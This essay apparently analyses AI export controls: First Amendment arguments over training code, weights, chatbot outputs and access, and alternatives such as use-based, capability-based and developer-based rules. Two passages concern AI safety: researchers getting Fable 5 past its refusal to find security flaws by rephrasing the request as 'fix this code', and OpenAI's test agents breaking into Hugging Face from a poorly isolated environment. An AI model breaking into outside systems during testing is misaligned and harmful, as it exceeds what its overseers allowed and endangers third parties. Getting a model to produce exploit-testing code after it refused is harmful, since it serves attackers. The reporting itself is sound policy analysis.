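Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit in July 2026, after foreign users regained access to Anthropic's models, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case produced no ruling on whether a control on an AI model restricts speech. Whoever challenges the next control will probably cite *Bernstein*, in which a Ninth Circuit panel protected encryption source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. How much that reasoning would help a challenger depends on what the government restricts.

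| What the rule restricts | Does the reasoning about source code carry over? | Who has the best free-speech claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training a model | Almost entirely | The programmer who publishes it |
| Model weights | Weakly | Researchers who share and study them |
| The model's answers | Not directly, but other arguments apply | Users who want to read them |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Hardly at all | Users in the United States |

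### Training code

A training program is ordinary source code that sets out a model's design and the steps for adjusting its weights. Programmers read it to learn how the model works. Even Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, separates weights from the source code and research behind them. He prints a toy model's code beside its weights and writes that anyone with basic Python can follow the code, while a skilled engineer could not interpret the weights.

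Protected code can still be restricted. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A government would find it harder to show that training code does harm, because training code produces a leading model only with a great deal of data and thousands of chips, while encryption source code becomes a working program with a few keystrokes. Courts could strike down restrictions on training code and still allow restrictions on the trained model.

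### The case for protecting weights

The best argument for protecting weights is that a paper can report a model's design and test scores, but other scientists need the weights to check those scores, look for hidden flaws, or study how the model stores what it has learned. Judge Fletcher gave a similar reason for protecting source code, which other cryptographers could compile and test. Rozenshtein reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the government that controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

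Another worry about licensing is that officials could favour some researchers over others when deciding who may publish weights. But under *Lakewood*, the newspaper-rack case, a challenger would first have to show that publishing weights is closely connected to expression.

### The case against

Nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. Rozenshtein argues that they serve mainly as instructions to a machine, which makes them more like object code than source code. The 2024 Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin to understand a medium-sized model. It argues that weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that a person intend to convey a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it.

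Sharing a model's weights does teach people about the model, but Rozenshtein thinks that treating it as protected speech for that reason would protect too much. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. By the same reasoning, robbing a bank would be protected because it shows people how to rob a bank.

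The fact that people can't read model weights is not a strong reason to deny them First Amendment protection. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital photograph either, yet the photograph is protected because a person took it for others to see. The stronger objection is that weights don't carry any particular message from the developer, and a model's generality supports this objection. According to the joint essay, developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, including things that no one at the company knows or believes. An artist who trained a small model to produce a single work would have a better claim to be expressing something.

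Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because players never read its object code, and a ban on weights that stopped people from using AI models might fail for the same reason. If someone published weights as a protest against regulation, a court would apply the fairly lenient *O'Brien* test.

The case against protection is stronger than the case for it when a company releases a product, but it is less convincing when a scientist publishes weights with a paper about them. The scientist could ask a court to exempt that publication without striking down the whole rule, which is roughly how Judge Nelson, who dissented in *Bernstein*, would have handled Snuffle.

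### The exclusion for published material

Developers who publish their weights may not need a constitutional argument. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the Commerce Department's export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Weights that people can download but are forbidden to share might not qualify.

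The regulation has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets certain conditions, and so do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The department could add a third exception for the weights of models above a compute threshold. It would have to defend that exception in court, and the gun files would be its closest precedent because they are also machine-ready instructions.

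Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might have helped Anthropic, because it covers widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic never gave the software to the millions of people who could use Fable 5. The exclusion also doesn't automatically cover the model's answers. Just Security points out that a chatbot writes each answer for one person, which is not the same as publishing it.

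### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

People can read a chatbot's answers, but it is not clear who is speaking. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that no one communicates when a model produces text. He considers the question urgent because he thinks effective safety laws must limit what models can produce. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reach the same conclusion by arguing that models have no intentions. They add that if the output is not speech, users have no free-speech right to receive it.

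One reply is that the developer speaks through its choices. A Lawfare essay responding to Salib likens a company selecting training data and fine-tuning a model to a publisher setting a newspaper's editorial direction, but concedes that developers do not intend or foresee everything their models generate. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority treated social media companies' decisions about what to show as editorial judgement. Paradis (2024) also starts from *Moody* in arguing that laws aimed at language models raise serious First Amendment questions. The comparison with social media is imperfect because a social media company arranges posts that people wrote, while a developer only indirectly influences any one answer.

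Barthold's better argument is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so a court could protect the reader without deciding who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. But people had written that propaganda, so the case doesn't settle whether readers have the same right when no human chose the words.

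The one recent ruling on the point, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, leaves both positions open. The case was a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversations with an AI character. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026). She let the product-liability and negligence claims proceed, but also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output. She ruled on an early motion in 2025, and the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could consider the question.

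Branum, who works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects to Salib's view on practical grounds. If the Constitution protected only human words, officials and websites would have to sort human text from machine text, which no existing tool does reliably, and people might have to prove who they are before posting. This is a serious problem for rules about social media, but it matters much less for an export control on a named model, where everybody knows what produced the answers. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that courts should look at evidence of human involvement case by case, and thinks today's chatbots still have enough of it.

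If answers do count as speech, their protection depends largely on how lawmakers write the rule. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that a law regulating a chatbot's message faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling goal. A ban on explaining missile guidance would probably face this test. The joint essay predicts that courts will be more lenient with safety laws. It also notes that the Supreme Court has allowed restrictions on speech that is part of a crime or that materially helps foreign terrorists.

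### Access, and Legion's argument

A person who loses access to a hosted model loses a tool for reading and writing. The EFF, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that free expression requires access to such tools and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear standards. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. The joint essay's contributors agree that the First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection, but less than it gives speech.

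Foreign users abroad have the weakest claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American person or company that also lost access, such as Legion, would be a better plaintiff.

Legion based its case on statutes. MLex reports that it invoked the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model. Its speech argument came from IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind most American sanctions. The Berman Amendment, a provision of IEEPA, bars the President from using that law to block trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion put Fable 5 and its answers in this category in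 its complaint.

Legion's argument was more relevant than it first appears, because the Export Control Reform Act bars the department from using the Act to control items that IEEPA exempts (U.S. Code, *§ 4813. Additional authorities*). The argument can seem less relevant because the June letter did not cite IEEPA and Harvard Law Review describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the export rules lack.

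The Berman Amendment argument still had two weaknesses. First, the amendment does not cover certain items that export law already controls, which is why the same argument failed for Bernstein in 1997. That exception refers to a 1979 export statute, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, so a court would have to decide how much of the exception survives. Second, the Treasury applies the amendment only to material that already exists. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, which looks more like providing a service than exporting a finished film.

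The US government has relied on the exemption when it helped its case. In the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a separate sanctions case, its lawyers cited the exemption to argue that the plaintiffs had not shown that limits on "services" would restrict their activities at all.

### Would a threshold fare better than a licence?

Like a key-length limit, a compute threshold would avoid part of the objection that succeeded in *Bernstein*, because it leaves officials little discretion. A count of FLOP also has nothing to do with any message, so a court would probably treat the rule as content-neutral and apply a test that is easier for the government to pass. A rule based on "significant generality" would be more open to challenge, because officials could stretch the words to cover a developer they disliked.

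A threshold that covered every model above 10^26 FLOP would also make it much harder for a company to claim that the government was punishing it as a critic. A company can make that claim whether or not its models are speech. The EFF suspects that the June letter may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The EFF regards the Pentagon's earlier sanctions as unconstitutional retaliation, and by June 2026 a court had issued a preliminary injunction against them.

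But a threshold is less precise than a decision about one model. Even under the easier test, a rule must not restrict much more speech than it needs to, and a challenger could point to harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it. California's SB 1047 tried to address this by using compute only to decide which developers had to act. Those developers could certify that a model lacked specified dangerous abilities, or add safeguards that would probably have ruled out publishing the weights. The joint essay concluded that the bill was constitutional, provided that officials actually read the certificates. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on it.

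Judges might defer to the government under either approach. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that courts generally uphold export agencies' decisions, as the judge in *Karn* did.

What the law does when a developer crosses the line probably matters more than how lawmakers draw it. A ban on training would be the hardest restriction to attack with *Bernstein*, because it stops work on a developer's own computers before there is anything to publish. Developers would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information is speech. A court might well answer that running chips is conduct, but it could still ask why the government had to ban training when it could have controlled release.

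A ban on publishing weights comes closest to Bernstein's situation. If the ban worked through licences, the government would need clear criteria, deadlines and court review to be reasonably safe from a similar challenge. A flat ban would avoid the problem of discretion but would leave researchers with no way to get permission. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach in *Junger*, the government would also have to show that the ban directly reduced a real harm, which would be difficult if people could already download a comparable model from China.

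*Bernstein* has little bearing on reporting requirements, because they compel a company to speak rather than prevent it from speaking. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, such as how much compute a developer used. They are less tolerant of rules that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with a social media company against a California law that made it report how it defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could try the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk, though test results are much closer to plain fact.

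### What a European court would ask

All these arguments rest on American law, where the outcome depends heavily on whether something counts as speech. *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), an article in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, examines whether chatbot output has constitutional protection in Europe and whether that would limit lawmakers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business as well as the freedom to receive and impart information, so a developer would have a claim even if weights were not expression. Judges would then ask whether the restriction had a clear legal basis, served a legitimate public aim and was proportionate to it, without starting from a presumption that a licence requirement is unlawful. A developer challenging the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to argue that the figure covers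 too many harmless models, or that lighter duties would work as well.

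## Where does the comparison with encryption fail, and what other lines could regulators draw?

Opponents of controls on AI models rely partly on the courts, but many also argue that such controls will fail in practice because the encryption limits of the 1990s did. The argument became common again after the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. "We already ran this experiment," wrote Corgea, a software-security company. A sponsored article on the website of ISACA, an association of IT professionals, said that "you can't create export controls on mathematics", especially when researchers publish their work and competitors can rebuild it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris joked about reviving the 1990s T-shirts labeled as munitions.

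According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity*, the usual lesson from encryption is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. They add that AI models with published weights raise the same problem, and that experts take their knowledge with them when they move abroad.

The inference oversimplifies the 1990s, because the export limits did slow the spread of strong encryption. It also relies on AI models being like encryption programs in the ways that mattered, and they are only partly alike.

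### Chips and money

Anyone with a personal computer could write a strong cipher from a published description. In reply to the encryption argument, Gretzinger argues in *The Chip, Not the Code* that the basic design of today's AI models and many of the training methods are also public, but nobody can use them to build a leading model without a huge number of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They also report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. A government that can restrict chip supplies therefore has power over AI developers that it never had over cryptographers.

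That hold is strongest over the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that by 2026 a developer could reproduce a 2023 model for less than $10 million, when the original had cost tens of millions to train, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The hold also depends on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says the United States must choose between making deals with China and rigorously enforcing its chip controls.

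Hardware still matters after a developer publishes a model's weights, which was hardly true of a published cipher. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the file would be about 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold it in memory. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a company, a university or a criminal group that can rent the chips. Smaller models with the same abilities will probably follow.

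### Withdrawing access

By the time prosecutors began investigating the author of PGP, copies had spread abroad and nobody could recall them. But Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening because its customers had never had copies of the model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships.

A government that uses this power gives foreigners a reason to seek alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although many European countries were American allies.

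AI shows signs of a similar shift. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They published that figure less than three weeks after the June letter, so the letter can explain little of the growth, and low prices probably explain more.

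Withdrawing a model denies people less when they can get similar capabilities elsewhere. In an open letter reported by SC Media, security specialists told the Commerce Secretary that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named several alternatives, including an earlier open-weight Kimi model. But when British and American government testers examined the newer Kimi K3 in July, they found it far behind the best closed models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers gave it 41 recently discovered flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. It fully breached a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

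The two accounts are compatible. The specialists said that the technique behind the government's order only made the model review code for security flaws, which is much easier than building a complete attack. People who lost access to the best closed models that summer could still review code, but they lost a real advantage in attacking systems or testing defences. The advantage was temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at other chokepoints.

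### Who wants the technology?

Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Banks, shops, hospitals and eventually the armed forces wanted it, and their support helped end the export limits. A general AI model can help its user attack somebody else, so fewer people might defend unrestricted access.

In practice AI has a large constituency too, partly because the skills that help attackers also help defenders. The security specialists made this point in their June letter. In July a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mozilla argued in a joint statement in favour of open-weight models that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Another letter, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked officials to tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, users and deployment, not to its publication.

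The AI industry, however, is more divided than the encryption industry was. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign the joint statement as first published, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite about Chinese open-weight models in Washington that week. A company that sells access to its models may benefit if the government restricts free competitors. American encryption vendors mostly shared the goal of exporting stronger products. A government that wants to control AI can therefore find allies in the industry, and it may find more as falling costs make free models stronger competitors.

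### A setting and an ability

In another respect, AI is harder to control than encryption was. A vendor could make an encryption product exportable by shortening the key without affecting the rest of the program, but a developer has no equivalent way to reduce a model's generality. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the model usually retains the ability to carry them out.

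Moussouris, who read the unpublished research behind the June letter, gives an example. The researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in programs with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and with several manual steps turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. A script that tests whether a flaw is gone can also show that the flaw was there. Moussouris argues that no one can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic had sent her the paper and asked for her opinion, and she opposed the control, but her argument does not depend on trusting either of them, because a model has to recognise a flaw to repair it.

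Another difficulty is that many narrow products contain a general model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that developers of older, task-specific systems usually had to build a new model for each new task. A company can now fine-tune a general model to screen job applicants. Wang and colleagues still class the result as general-purpose, because fine-tuning adjusts the model without removing the broad knowledge that lets it do other things. Similarly, the export version of Netscape's browser contained a 128-bit cipher that a free patch could unlock.

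A law that classifies AI products by their underlying model may subject a modest hiring tool to duties meant for the most powerful systems. If the law instead classifies products by what customers can do with them, a developer can present a general model as a collection of narrow products. This problem will grow as general models get cheaper and companies put them into more products.

The encryption precedent is a poor guide to controls on the newest closed models, which need scarce chips and stay on their developers' computers. It is a much better guide to controls on abilities that are a year or two old, because by then more developers can afford to train a model with those abilities and somebody has usually published one.

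### Rules for particular uses

Instead of setting a generality threshold, regulators could base rules on how people use AI, on specific dangerous abilities, or on the size of the developer, or they could regulate individual models.

| Line | What it does better than a generality threshold | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Particular uses | Fits the rule to the harm and needs no definition of generality | Misses dangers that arise before anyone uses the product |
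| Specific dangerous capabilities | Measures the danger itself, including in narrow models | Misses dangers that nobody tests for |
| Large developers | Is easy to check and can cover unreleased models | Misses small developers with dangerous models |
| Named models | Works quickly and needs no general definition | Leaves other developers guessing |

Wang and colleagues argue for the first approach. Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and privacy, and one set of rules can cover many of these systems. A general model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce software. Those uses raise different problems and share only the technical features of the model, such as its size and training compute. Rules based on those features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A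 compute threshold may cover a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads misinformation.

They also warn that technical definitions encourage evasion, and give an example from farming. European law regulated crops that scientists had altered with recombinant DNA, one method of genetic engineering. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. Those crops fell outside the rules, although they may be no safer. A rule based on crop safety would have covered both methods.

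Export law already contains some controls on use. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that control lists typically cover software "specially designed" for a listed item, such as a weapon. A model trained on an arms maker's own labelled images might fit that description. A general model the company bought off the shelf usually would not, so these lists cover narrow models more easily than general ones. Governments can partly fill this gap with catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted software if the buyer intends to use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo. SIPRI suggests that governments state more clearly which other uses should trigger a control, such as putting a model into a fully autonomous weapon. But officials can rarely see a file cross a border, and an exporter may not know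 what the buyer plans to do.

### Dangers without a use

A rule about uses works best when somebody identifiable is using the system for a known purpose. Some of the most serious risks don't meet those conditions. Someone who steals a model's weights may use them for anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. No customer was using them, so a law on AI in hiring, lending or medicine would not have applied.

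Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that those agents went rogue, because OpenAI's staff had lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Their criticism of OpenAI is fair, and it strengthens the case for a rule that applies before release, because someone has to be responsible for containing a model while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm the rules cause. They think catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over an advanced system, can justify such rules, because punishing someone afterwards may be useless. They therefore object less to a threshold that triggers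 safety tests than to one used to regulate hiring, copyright and misinformation together.

They would also add controls on the steps between a dangerous idea and the harm. Someone who gets a weapon design from a chatbot still needs biological materials, equipment and a laboratory. Governments can screen orders for those materials and license the people who handle them, whichever model gave the advice. These controls are a good answer for biological weapons but help much less with hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer and a connection to the victim's network.

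### Tests for dangerous abilities

A government worried about hacking could test models for hacking ability and ignore generality. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities. That American body, which helped test Kimi K3, would also update the definition as the technology changes. The EU can already amend its compute threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

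A test of this kind avoids the hardest argument about generality, which is over what to include. In the V8 test, a model either ran its own code or did not, and another tester can repeat the attack. A rule based on such tests would also cover a narrow model that was unusually good at designing toxins and exempt a general model that was poor at everything dangerous.

The results are still uncertain because Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from one benchmark of only 41 tasks, which left a wide margin of error. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Wang and colleagues add that a general model's performance can change greatly with the prompt, further training or the software around it. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability, and it can be dangerous in ways no one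 thought to test.

Like a generality score, such a test cannot be run before training, so a regulator would still need another measure for advance warning, such as planned compute or the developer's size.

### Duties on large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A legislature could define "large" by annual revenue or by spending on AI research. Auditors already check figures like these, and a company would know in advance that it had to comply.

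A duty on the company suits the Hugging Face incident better than the other approaches because it can cover how the company tests unreleased models, protects its weights and supervises its agents. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether each new version is a different model. Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish a model's weights, and this duty could apply in both cases.

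A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, however advanced its models are. A threshold based on research spending would include that laboratory, but might also include a car maker that spends heavily on self-driving software. Companies could also move spending between subsidiaries or relabel it, so the law would have to count related firms together and define AI research. That definition could bring back part of the argument about narrow and general systems.

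Company size is also a proxy for danger, and a rule based on it misses developers who catch up cheaply. A small firm that distils a leading model spends far less than the company that built it, and a foreign developer may be beyond the regulator's reach. For now, the companies that spend the most are mostly the ones that develop the largest models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute thresholds also exempt small developers, because the biggest training runs cost so much. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can identify the leading companies by tracking chips and energy as long as progress depends on larger training runs. If progress came mainly from other methods, a rule based on company size would still cover today's leaders, but both it and a compute threshold could miss a newcomer.

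### One model at a time

Officials can also skip the definition and decide about each model separately. The main attraction is speed, as the June letter shows. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the government found the letter's restriction hard to sustain because comparable models were available elsewhere. But Cody also reports that officials lifted it after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so the letter may have given the government bargaining power. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sees export controls as a way to restrain AI companies.

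The same power lets officials punish a company they dislike. The EFF objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review, and argued that any restrictions must be rational and evenhanded. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, said that by August 2026 the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Rasser (2026) wants the government to have a response between doing nothing and shutting AI down. Published criteria and a choice of milder orders, such as limiting one feature or requiring a repair by a fixed date, would reduce the problem, but officials would act somewhat more slowly.

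China routinely reviews individual models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service offered to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. Offering a service to the public triggers the review, so officials don't need a generality threshold. The system also enforces the state's content controls, and it would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. In the United States, compulsory approval of this kind might face a challenge like Bernstein's.
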